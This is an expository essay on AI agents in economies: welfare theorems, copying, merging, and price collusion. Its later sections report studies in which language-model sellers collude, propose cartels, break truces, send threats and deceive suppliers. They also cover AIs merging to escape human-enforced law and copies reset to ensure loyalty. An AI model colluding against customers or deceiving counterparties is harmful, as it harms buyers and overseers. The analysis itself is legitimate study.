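An AI adviser might do more good by slowing persuaders down than by arguing with them. If speed and volume give AI persuaders their advantage, an adviser could remove much of it by cutting every message to 50 words, but it would then choose which 50 words its user saw. Two advisers assigned to opposite sides would be safer, since each could point out what the other had left out. They would need to come from different developers, and even then they might make many of the same mistakes.

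Advisers could also supply the challenges that Mill thought every belief needs, at any time and on any subject. Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who really believed them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives this some support, as it found that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. An adviser that agrees with its user may therefore be a weak opponent. AI agents have less need of debate to remind them why they hold a belief, because they can store the reasons with it, but they would still need somebody to tell them when those reasons were wrong.

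## Market efficiency and whose preferences count

An inspector can prove a woman wrong if a persuader has convinced her that an unsafe bridge is safe, but has nothing to check if the persuader has convinced her that she wants a bigger car. Economists mostly take such wants as given and ask how well a market satisfies them. The standard answer comes from two theorems that Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into their modern form in the early 1950s.

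### The two welfare theorems

In a competitive equilibrium, each consumer buys the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford, each firm maximises its profit, and supply meets demand for every good. By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient under these conditions:

1. Everybody takes prices as given, because nobody trades enough to move them.
2. Everything that affects anyone's welfare has a price, which rules out unpriced pollution, for example.
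3. However much a consumer has, some slightly different bundle would suit her better.
4. The numbers of people and goods are finite.

To prove this, suppose another feasible allocation made Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann's new bundle must cost more than her old one, or she would have bought it. Nobody else's new bundle can cost less than their old one, or they could have bought it and used the change to make themselves better off. The new allocation therefore costs more in total. But firms were already maximising profit at these prices, so the economy can't produce anything worth more, and no such allocation exists.

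Conversely, by the second theorem, any Pareto efficient allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if a government first redistributes what people own. This requires further conditions, mainly that preferences and production are "convex". Preferences are convex if a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. Convex production rules out economies of scale, which are large in AI because a developer pays a great deal to train a model and very little to copy it. The transfers must also be "lump-sum", meaning that nobody can change their transfer by behaving differently.

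Neither theorem relies on mortality, slow thinking or any other human limit. The first applies to anything that has preferences and a budget. But Pareto efficiency is a weak standard. If one person owned everything and wanted to keep it all, the allocation would be efficient. The usual versions of the theorems also assume that everyone could survive without trading and that the list of participants is fixed.

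### Capital, delegate or consumer

That list matters more once it might include AIs. Elija Perrier has restated each theorem for advanced AI in two papers. The *Post-AGI Economies* paper on the first theorem points out that whether an allocation is efficient may depend on an AI's status.

Suppose a data centre has spare power at night, enough to run an AI agent that its owner would otherwise switch off. If the agent is a piece of capital, switching it off makes nobody worse off. But if it is a consumer that prefers to keep running, switching it off is inefficient, because the power would have benefited it at nobody's expense. Now suppose a greenhouse could use the power instead. For transferring the power to be a Pareto improvement, the greenhouse has to compensate the owner, and also the agent if it is a consumer.

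If the agent is a delegate, its own preferences don't count, and the theorem applies to its principal only if the agent chooses what the principal would have chosen. Perrier shows that small misjudgements cause limited losses. For example, if an agent never misjudges the value of a bundle to its principal by more than $5, the bundle it buys is worth at most $10 less to her than the best one. In the worst case, it overvalues the bundle it buys by $5 and undervalues the best one by $5.

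This guarantee assumes that the principal's preferences stay fixed. Perrier treats unpriced influence on those preferences as a separate failure, since a company could sell a service cheaply and make its money by changing what its customers want.

### Delegates that misread their principals

Delegates' mistakes can also affect people who don't use them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm. At given prices, an agent may buy its principal the wrong things, as she might have done herself. When many agents make mistakes, prices themselves may stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together prevent this second harm:

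- The market is large, so each consumer has little effect on the price.
- The agents' mistakes average out to zero and are independent of one another.

Suppose a million households each want ten apples a week, and each household's agent typically orders about two too many or two too few. If the errors are independent, some households get eight apples and others twelve, but the total is typically off by only about 2,000 apples out of ten million, which hardly affects the price. If instead all the agents run on the same model and each orders one apple too many, demand is 10% too high. The price rises, and growers plant trees to supply extra apples that households don't want.

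The second condition is harder to meet. Models from competing companies shared many of their errors in Kohli's language test, and nobody knows how many they would share when shopping. If the correlation were 0.4, about what that test found, the million orders would typically be off by about 1.26 million apples in total, even if the errors averaged zero over time. Adding households would not reduce the error as a percentage of the total ordered.

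Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which AI agents' mistaken choices change the shape of demand and lead sellers to charge less, which can leave consumers better off overall. Errors may do more damage where there are no prices. In another model they cite, AI "clones" of people search an unlimited pool of other clones for the best partner. If enough traits matter, even small errors in the clones lead to worse matches than meeting just two people in person.

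### Machines that make machines

Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a much more extreme failure, in which human consumption falls to zero. Their economy uses hardware and electricity to make two things, goods for people and more hardware. The model makes four main assumptions about the machines:

- Software on each machine determines how many new machines it makes before it makes anything for people.
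- Each machine installs its own software on every machine it makes, and nobody can edit that software.
- A machine lasts for one round of production.
- People own a fixed supply of electricity, and firms decide how much of it each machine gets.

The efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and then makes goods for people. Suppose a copying error creates a few machines that make an average of 1.1 replacements before they make any goods.

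If buyers can read the software, the market can keep the error from spreading. The price of the faulty machines can fall to zero. If it does, a firm gains nothing from extra copies and gives those machines less electricity. But if all machines happen to sell for the same price, the faulty ones spread even though buyers can recognise them.

If buyers can't tell the machines apart, every machine gets the same price and the same electricity. The faulty line grows by 10% a round while the others only replace themselves, so after 50 rounds it is about 117 times its original size, provided it is still too rare to affect prices. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines, and there are so many that each gets just enough electricity to make one copy of itself. A machine that made anything for people would then make less than one copy, and its line would die out. The first theorem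 fails here because machines that differ in an important way have the same price.

Most surprisingly, Ely and Szentes prove that anything short of perfect transparency leads to zero human consumption, even when buyers can almost tell the machines apart. Suppose buyers can measure how many copies a machine made, with an error of up to 0.1 either way. A reading above 1.1 proves that the machine is faulty. If errors become steadily rarer as they approach the 0.1 limit, a machine that makes 1.01 copies gives such a reading about once in 200 measurements. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, its line still grows by about 0.5% a round. Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because a smaller fault can still spread.

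That proof assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero at the limits. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, inspectors would detect the same machine's fault 5% of the time. Scrapping its copies would then shrink its line by about 4% a round, and lines with larger faults would shrink faster. So a market with imperfect information might protect people, depending on how its inspectors' errors are distributed.

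The argument depends even more on the assumption that nobody can edit the software. At present, people choose which model runs on which chips, and a buyer who could wipe each new machine and install a trusted version would end the faulty line. That will be harder if AI systems take over building their successors, because a buyer would need some way to know which version to trust.

### A wage below subsistence

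People can lose everything even if buyers have perfect information and every market works. Suppose a woman needs 10 units of energy a day for food and heating, and an AI can do her work for 2. Anyone can run another copy of the AI at that cost, so no employer will pay her more than 2 units a day. She still gains from trade, since she would have nothing without it, but she can't live on her wage.

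The outcome is Pareto efficient, because keeping her alive would take 8 units a day from somebody who would rather keep them. Her neighbour does the same work for the same wage but also owns solar panels that produce 30 units a day. He has 32 units a day and lives comfortably.

Coles and Hammond worked out the general theory in *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (1993), long before anyone applied it to AI. They dropped the usual assumption that everyone can survive without trade, and found that with minor changes both welfare theorems still hold. Their main example is a farming economy. Suppose it has 100 farmers and 80 plots of land. Each plot needs one worker and yields a tonne of grain, and each person needs half a tonne to survive, so the harvest could feed 160 people. Sixty of the farmers own all the land.

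With 100 workers competing for 80 jobs, the wage falls below half a tonne, and the 40 landless farmers can't live on it. Twenty of them starve. There are then as many workers as jobs, and the wage settles at exactly half a tonne, which is enough for the other 20 to live on. The 60 landowners have the remaining 70 tonnes. No market has failed, and the result is efficient because saving anyone else would mean taking grain from a survivor.

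People who cared about the starving might want to give them some of that grain. But Coles and Hammond note that such charity is a public good, so each donor may leave it to the others.

In this example, the farmers' wage stops falling and recovers because nobody can replace the workers who die. With AI, employers could replace them. If employers can run another AI for 2 units, human wages stay at 2 however many people starve, so only people with another source of income survive.

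### Redistribution before trade

Coles and Hammond also compare remedies. If the 100 farmers shared the land equally, each could grow 0.8 tonnes. A 62.5% tax on rent would raise 50 tonnes, enough to give everybody half a tonne. But subsidising food with taxes on land or wages would save nobody. Producers' prices would rise until consumers paid the same prices as before, at least in a model where land and labour always combine in fixed proportions.

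The remedies that work are examples of the second theorem. If an economy produces enough energy for everyone, its government could give each person a right to at least 10 units a day and leave the rest to the market, with competition as fierce as before. Survival violates the theorem's convexity condition because a person either lives or dies, with nothing in between. Coles and Hammond show that the theorem still holds in a very large population under some extra conditions.

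AI agents create further difficulties. The *Post-AGI Economies* paper on the second theorem sets out what the standard proof would need, including:

- **A stable list of participants.** If a government works out transfers for a thousand agents and one of them makes ten thousand copies before trading starts, the sums are wrong.
- **Protection for rights that money can't replace.** An agent might accept no payment, however large, for losing the right to refuse changes to its values. A transfer of money can't make up for that loss, so the government would have to protect the right itself.
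- **Settled preferences.** An agent may choose as if it had different preferences in different situations. Somebody then has to decide which ones count. Even if they are settled when the government makes its transfers, a persuader could change them before the agent spends the money.

Perrier does not rule out reaching the same allocation another way, but these conditions make it harder to assume that the right transfers of money can make a market's outcome fair without further intervention.

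### Who counts when agents can create agents

If agents can copy themselves, the number of consumers depends on economic decisions, and the ordinary definition of Pareto efficiency doesn't cover comparisons between outcomes with different numbers of consumers. *Efficiency with Endogenous Population Growth* (Golosov, Jones and Tertilt, 2007) addresses the same problem for human births and proposes two definitions of efficiency, which differ in how they treat people who are never born.

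A-efficiency compares only those who are alive in both of two possible outcomes. An outcome is A-efficient if no alternative would make one of these people better off without making another worse off. P-efficiency also includes everyone who could have been born, so it requires judging how well off people are if they never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether such a judgement makes sense.

In one of the examples that Golosov and colleagues give, a parent has 100 units to spend and each child costs 24 to raise. The arithmetic also works for an AI agent that pays 24 units to make each copy and cares about its copies as much as itself. Each agent's wellbeing is the square root of what it consumes, and the original adds up its own and its copies':

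| Copies | Units for each agent | Total by which the original decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 38 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 10.6 |

The original would choose to make two copies. But making only one is also A-efficient, because a second would cut the first copy's share from 38 units to 17.3. So even an agent that cares about its copies can have interests that conflict with theirs.

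The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about a crowded world. Suppose a billion copies each have a life barely better than never existing. A world with fewer copies could never be an improvement under P-efficiency, because the missing copies would count as losers, but it could be under A-efficiency, which does not count them.

Golosov and colleagues prove a version of the first theorem for each definition. The theorem assumes that each family, or "dynasty", makes the best use of its joint resources, and that families affect one another only through prices. Having children who will compete for scarce land lowers other people's wages, but it isn't inefficient because the effect works through prices. By the same reasoning, it isn't inefficient for an owner to run so many AI copies that human wages fall to 2 units. Pollution, however, harms people in ways that prices don't reflect.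 A tax on pollution doesn't charge parents for the pollution their children will cause, so the government may need to tax births as well. If copies of an AI caused unpriced harm, a tax on copying might be justified for the same reason.

### Digital minds and the utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", which gets far more happiness from any resource than others lose by giving it up. If the aim is to maximise total happiness, everyone should sacrifice everything to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and no real person comes close to being one. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* explains that human biology limits how long people live, how much joy they can feel and how much they benefit from extra resources, but these limits may be looser for machines.

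Suppose there are 1,000 units of energy a day, enough to support either 100 people or 500 AIs. If an AI's life is as good as a person's, total happiness is five times as high with only AIs as with only people. If an AI's life is ten times as good, total happiness is fifty times as high. Pareto efficiency doesn't add up happiness across individuals, so it never requires people to hand over anything they own. But it doesn't protect people if the AIs already own the energy.

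A large number of ordinary AIs could have the same effect as one monster. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a universal basic income would need limits on AI reproduction almost immediately. If 1,000 agents share 10,000 units equally, each gets 10. If one of them then makes 9,000 copies of itself, each agent gets 1, and the original and its copies collect 90% of the total. A rule that copies must divide the original's share would protect everyone else, but could leave the copies with too little to run on. Bostrom and Shulman point out that voting has a similar problem. If somebody can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a society must either change one person, one vote or regulate who creates new minds.

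### Whether AI preferences should count

The main argument for counting AI preferences is that an agent's moral status shouldn't depend on what it is made of. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on neurons or silicon and however they came to exist. If some AIs have experiences, an economy that treats all AIs as capital could harm those AIs on a vast scale, much as factory farming harms animals, and still count as perfectly efficient because the measure of efficiency would leave out their preferences.

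The most common argument against counting AI preferences is that nobody knows whether any current AI is conscious. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, therefore counts only human and planetary flourishing for now, but would revise the list if credible evidence of AI sentience emerged. Whether AIs have stable preferences is also unclear. Hadfield and Koh cite some experiments in which language models chose as consistently as the rational consumers of economic theory, and others that cast doubt on whether their preferences are stable.

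Even if an AI were certainly conscious, another objection would remain, which is that its developer can choose many of its preferences. A change is a Pareto improvement only if it makes no one who counts worse off. Suppose a company builds one agent that strictly prefers the present distribution of wealth to every alternative. Any change to the distribution would make that agent worse off, so the present distribution is Pareto efficient. A company could make any other distribution efficient in the same way.

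Human preferences are not entirely independent either. Ruan notes that AI systems can create the wants they satisfy, so what people buy may be poor evidence of what is good for them. But nobody can quickly create large numbers of adult humans with chosen preferences.

Consent has a similar weakness. Bostrom and Shulman think AIs capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without it, but that consent alone won't always protect them. If employers favour unusually compliant workers, one compliant agent could copy itself many times, creating an enormous exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to their treatment.

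These objections are mainly about who gets to create AIs, and with what preferences. They don't show that an AI's suffering matters less than a person's. Bostrom and Shulman make the same distinction, arguing that minds of equal moral status need not have identical rights, and that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. A society could therefore protect AIs from cruelty without letting whoever creates the most AIs decide what counts as efficient.

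### Where long life helps

Mortality can also make markets less efficient. In 1958 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that the first theorem can fail when there is an endless succession of overlapping generations.

Suppose everyone lives for two years, and receives three apples when young and one when old. Apples rot within the year. Everyone would prefer to eat two apples each year, but the young can't arrange this by trading with the old, who will die before they can repay them. Each person therefore eats three apples and then one. If every young person gave an apple to an old one, the first old people would gain an apple, and everybody after them would have two apples in each year of life. Nobody would lose, because there is no last generation. The proof of the first theorem rules out such improvements by showing that they would cost more in total than the market allocation. That comparison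 is meaningless here, because the total value of all future apples is infinite.

An agent that lived forever could solve this problem. If it owned even a small fixed share of every year's apples, it would have infinite wealth at these prices and would try to buy more apples than exist. Prices would have to change until the total value of future apples was finite, and the theorem would hold again. This is a modest advantage of long-lived agents, since a public pension can produce the same transfer among mortals. It also improves only efficiency, and the immortal agent could end up owning most of the apples.

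### Equal budgets for everyone's agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests a way to make markets among AI delegates fairer. Each user's agent would start with the same amount of a virtual currency and use it to bid for resources. If two agents want the same hotel room, the one whose user cares less about it can let the other have it in return for a payment, then spend the payment on something its user cares about more.

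This approach resembles the second theorem, since the designers first choose what everybody starts with and then let the agents trade. It suits delegates because the budgets belong to people, so nobody gains purchasing power by running more agents. The designers also don't have to decide whether the agents' own preferences count.

However, equal budgets don't give people equal bargaining power. Tomašev and colleagues themselves cite evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. More capable agents also got better deals in Anthropic's office market, where everyone had the same budget. An auction with fixed rules would leave less room for haggling, but a better agent might still choose more wisely what to bid for. Organisers could reduce the gap by giving everyone the same model, but the agents' mistakes would then be more likely to push prices in the same direction.

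The currency must also stay separate from ordinary money, or rich users could buy more of it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some exchange between the two will be necessary, because a completely sealed market would be useless, and they call for rules to control that exchange. Budgets would also become unequal as some agents made better trades than others, unless the organisers regularly handed out new ones.

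The proposal works less well if independent AIs receive budgets too, because their needs differ from people's. Suppose ten people and ten AIs share 140 units of energy a day. The people need 10 units each and the AIs 2, so 120 units would keep them all going. Equal shares give everyone 7, which leaves each person 3 units short and each AI with 5 to spare. A person whose labour is worth only 2 units a day couldn't buy enough to make up the shortfall. To keep everyone alive, the budgets would have to depend on need, and the organisers would have to stop AIs from claiming more by making copies or redesigning themselves to need more energy.

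## Rivals that can copy themselves, collude or merge

Rival sellers, opposing debaters and second opinions are useful only if they are independent of each other. Twenty bakeries that agree on a price give their town no more choice of price than one bakery would. Human organisations have stayed separate partly because large ones are hard to hold together, but AI agents may find large organisations much easier to hold together.

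### Why human organisations stop growing

Millidge asks why the ancient Egyptians never ruled the world. Conquered land pays for more troops, who can conquer more land, so the largest empire ought to keep growing. But a pharaoh can't lead every campaign himself. He has to send a general, who may try to take the throne, and appoint officials, who may keep the taxes they collect.

Communication also gets harder as an organisation grows, even if everybody is loyal. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so large organisations pass most instructions down a chain of managers. If each manager carries out 90% of what the one above intended, only 59% of the original intention is left after five managers.

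In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the economist Ronald Coase used costs like these to explain how large a firm becomes. A firm that buys from outsiders has to find them, haggle and write contracts. It can avoid those costs by doing the work itself, but then it has to supervise the work, and its managers make more mistakes as they take on more. Coase concluded that a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market.

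Firms will grow only if AI lowers the cost of organising work inside them by a larger proportion than it lowers the cost of using markets. Suppose a bakery spends $100 a week on arranging deliveries with an outside driver, on top of the price of the deliveries. Supervising its own driver would cost $70, so it hires one. Arranging oven repairs with an outside mechanic also costs $100 a week, but the managers are now busy and supervising the bakery's own mechanic would cost $120, so it keeps using the outside one. If AI agents halved all these costs, the bakery would make the same choices and stay the same size.

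### What copying changes

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a 2019 post, the cryptographer Wei Dai argues that a company run by copies of one AGI, or by AGIs all loyal to its chief executive, would avoid almost all the costs that come from workers wanting different things. For instance, nobody would hide information to win a promotion. The advantages of size would remain, so companies could grow far larger. Considering output alone, Dai sees no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, and thinks some countries might put everything they own under a single AGI to outcompete the rest.

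AI also gives larger developers an advantage. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer with twice as much computing power can train a better model and run twice as many copies of it. Its output therefore more than doubles, at least if prices don't fall.

Dai's argument addresses disloyalty better than miscommunication. Even loyal copies can overload headquarters with information, as in the chain of 100 cafés.

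Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, worked out what copying might do to organisations of emulations, which are software versions of particular human brains. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. It would have several advantages:

- **Productivity.** The group saves an emulation at its most alert. For each short task it starts a fresh copy from that saved state, then deletes the copy. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
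- **Training.** The group teaches thousands of copies by different methods, keeps the best and deletes the others.
- **Loyalty.** The group tests copies in staged situations until it finds a version it trusts. It then staffs an army or a bureaucracy with that version, and replaces each copy before experience can change its values.

The last of these would solve the pharaoh's problem, since every general would be the man who passed the test that morning.

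Most people would object to being deleted, but a few willing people would be enough, because each could supply any number of copies. Some might accept deletion because they think they would survive in another copy. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. If competition pushes wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware.

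Such groups could also threaten their neighbours. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90% of the attacker's population. A superorganism might accept those losses, which ordinary people never would, because it could replace the lost members from saved copies.

Copying doesn't guarantee shared aims, however. Two copies that both want a particular bakery to make money will agree on what to do, but if each wants to be rich itself, they become rivals as soon as the second one starts running. Shulman replies that even a selfish original has a reason to make its future copies care about each other, because if it cares equally about both, it will get more of what it wants that way.

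### Merging two sets of aims

Agents with different origins might get a similar result by merging. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, also from 2019, Dai suggests that two AIs could merge into one agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how much an agent wants it.

Suppose agents A and B share a piece of land. A wants a data centre there and B wants a greenhouse, but they could instead build a smaller data centre whose waste heat warms a smaller greenhouse.

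| Option | Value to A | Value to B | Score with equal weights | Score with 80% weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Greenhouse | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Smaller versions of both | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The merged agent builds both whenever A's weight is between about 36% and 67%, which includes equal weights. With 80% of the weight on A, it builds only the data centre.

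Bargaining sets the weights, and each side's strength depends on what it would get without a deal. If a fight would leave A with 4 and B with 3, B will refuse an 80% weight for A because B would then get nothing. If A could seize the land while losing 1, it would have 9 without a deal and would refuse the compromise, which gives it 7. Millidge compares the weights to equity, with some members owning a larger share of the merged mind's values than others.

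The values must also be on a common scale. If B multiplied all its values by ten, a merger with equal weights would build the greenhouse, so each side has a reason to exaggerate. A weighted sum can also be a poor way to share things. If A and B were dividing ten units of energy and each valued every additional unit as much as the last, the merged agent would give all ten to whichever had the larger weight. They could draw lots for the weights instead of agreeing on them in advance, which would at least give each a chance of getting the energy.

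The two agents could merge by building a successor in a place that both can inspect, handing over their resources to it in stages and then shutting down. They wouldn't need a court to enforce the deal afterwards. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots, much like retirees in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. Dai concludes that robots that merged wouldn't need those laws, so people might lose that protection. Dai also points out that an AI that people can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one they can't, so keeping an AI under human control could put it at a competitive disadvantage.

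A 2023 forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine, and that reading another AI's code may be about as useful as looking at a person's brain scan. Dai replied that AIs could still negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. But each side would have to check that the successor held those values, and developers can't yet do this reliably even for their own models.

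### Agents that read each other's code

Two agents might not need to merge to cooperate if each can see how the other will act. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players who meet only once end up with 1 point each.

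In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that could read the other player's program before choosing. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes his main finding, that mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium even in a game played once. The simplest program that achieves it has two rules:

1. If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, defect.

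If both players submit this program, both get 3. A player who submits anything else will face a defector and get 1 at most, so neither gains by switching.

Requiring the programs to be identical makes this approach fragile. One extra space in the other program, or a translation into another programming language, leads to defection even if both players wanted to cooperate. A more tolerant program could simulate the other one and copy whatever it does, but if the other program does the same, each simulation contains another and neither program ever finishes. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a simple remedy, which is to have the program cooperate without running a simulation a small share of the time, such as 5%. Two such programs stop after about 20 nested simulations on average, and both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this one still cooperates 5% of the time,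 but the defector averages only 1.2, well below the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

Exact matching would work better for AI agents than it sounds, because copies of a model have identical weights. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memories, which are rarely the same for agents with different owners. The method also needs secure hardware or an inspector both sides trust, to confirm that the program each agent has read is the one that will run.

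Cooperation between the players in a prisoner's dilemma can harm people outside the game. Two sellers could each submit the same program, which charges a high price if the other seller's program is identical and a low price otherwise. Both would then charge the high price, and their customers would pay more.

### Price-fixing without instructions

Sellers can keep prices high without reading each other's code. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning, a method that tries different actions and tracks the profit from each. The sellers couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude, but they settled above the competitive price, the price at which neither could earn more by changing its own price alone. When one cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and then both returned to the high price.

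Q-learning needs long and expensive training, so it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models, which need no such training. They told two GPT-4 agents to maximise long-run profit over 300 periods, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the rival was a computer. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions, profits came close to the monopoly level. Another version reminded the agents that lower prices usually bring more sales, which led to lower prices, but they were still above the competitive level.

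The agents' written plans often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged more. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily such collusion breaks down. Its "patient" agents maximised profit over a long period, and its short-sighted agents over a short one.

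| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient agent and a short-sighted one | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price, so the high prices weren't simply due to poor arithmetic. With five sellers, lasting collusion never appeared.

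Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets with four AI sellers that could not communicate, using cheap models from four providers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. On average, mixed markets were about as collusive as markets with one model. Among the mixed markets, only the one with an agent from each provider was significantly less collusive. Gemini tended to push prices up in mixed markets, but it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less.

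Lee's figures also show why it matters how quickly rivals respond. If all four sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 a period. A seller that undercuts the others by charging 1.50 earns 0.34 in that period, but only 0.08 in every later period if the others respond by charging the competitive price from then on. Undercutting therefore pays only if the seller values next period's profit at less than about 54% of today's. A shopkeeper who expects rivals to take a year to respond might still undercut them, but an AI agent whose rivals respond within a minute would get a minute of higher profit followed by years of lower profit.

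Long relationships may have a similar effect. In an exploratory test in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), language-model sellers that stayed in the same pairs ended up with prices further above the competitive level than sellers that changed partners every 20 rounds. AI agents that last for decades and never forget a rival's behaviour would have very long relationships.

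Most of this evidence comes from small simulated markets that no new seller can enter, but Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Sellers can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes simulated firms that divided up a market by product without communicating. It also describes research in which platforms and sellers separately learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents.

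Telling agents not to collude has limited effect. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) found that a warning in the instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a colluding firm could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. Adding a new seller that set its prices at random worked best, pushing prices below the competitive level for a market with such a seller. The threat of a third bakery could similarly restrain two bakeries with one owner.

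### Deals and betrayals

Some agents collude openly when they can talk. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which three sellers used their communication channel to agree on a fixed price from the first turn.

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had agents run rival vending-machine businesses at one location for a simulated year. The researchers instructed the agents to be profitable and neither encouraged nor forbade collusion. Of 2,583 emails between agents, 12.6% were misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or collusion. About 21% of these, or roughly 68 emails, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 asked a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, and offered supplier contacts in return. Agents that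 had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back.

These agents were much better at proposing cartels than at keeping to them. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then immediately sold its own at $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the same series of tests by Andon Labs. The model had noted that price-fixing might be illegal, but later moved towards it anyway.

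Customers have often relied on cartel members' dishonesty with one another to break up cartels. If developers make agents more trustworthy with one another, or if agents can prove what they will do, cartels may last longer. But agents could also come to treat customers more fairly. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three newer models played four games in September 2026 without colluding, though all three deceived their suppliers.

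### What might keep AI agents apart

If agents did become able to trust and merge with one another, Millidge thinks the result might resemble the change from single cells to animals. Merged minds could contain highly specialised parts, as a body contains liver cells. They might also behave more like slime moulds, whose cells come together for a time and then separate. As a merged mind grew, joining it might become more attractive than staying independent, until only one mind was left. Millidge suspects the process would end with this singleton, because it would have no competitors.

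Distance makes it harder for one set of values to spread. A message to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, takes more than four years to arrive, so a mind on Earth couldn't manage a colony there from day to day. It would have to send a copy or a successor and trust it. Millidge argues that the reach of any one set of values then depends on how slowly distant copies drift away from it. A mind that expected its colonists to end up with different aims might not send any. On Earth, signals arrive quickly enough that distance matters much less.

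Shulman's remedy for drift is to reset each copy to a saved state, but an agent that is reset every morning can't remember its customers or learn from the previous day's mistakes. It could leave itself notes, though these can also pass on whatever changed its aims.

Millidge calls another danger "mind cancer". Part of a merged mind may start copying itself for its own purposes, as a cancer cell does in a body. If an instance and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than a million after 20 days. The rest of the mind could watch for this, though copies of the rogue instance would be unreliable monitors. Controlling the hardware would be a firmer defence, because an instance can't run a million copies of itself without enough chips. Resetting the whole mind to a saved version would also work, provided that version didn't already contain the fault.

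These limits apply to agents that want to unite. The agents in the vending-machine tests were far from united, and some couldn't keep an agreement about the price of a drink. In the near future, the more realistic threat to competition is probably a few large firms that each run huge numbers of copies, or separate sellers that quietly keep prices high.

### Cooperation at whose expense

Whether outsiders should welcome cooperation depends largely on what it replaces. Suppose a town buys 10 cakes a day minus one for every dollar of the price, and the only cost of making a cake is $2 of grain. If one mill supplies one bakery, the mill does best by charging $6 for the flour in each cake, and the bakery then does best by charging $8 for the cake. Together they sell two cakes a day and make $12. If they merge, they do best by charging $6, which sells four cakes and makes $16, so both the owners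 and the customers gain.

Suppose two bakeries that mill their own flour sell identical cakes. Each undercuts the other until the price is $2, and the town buys eight cakes. If the bakeries merge, they will also charge $6, sell four cakes and make a profit of $16.

| Merger | Price before | Price after | Cakes sold before | Cakes sold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
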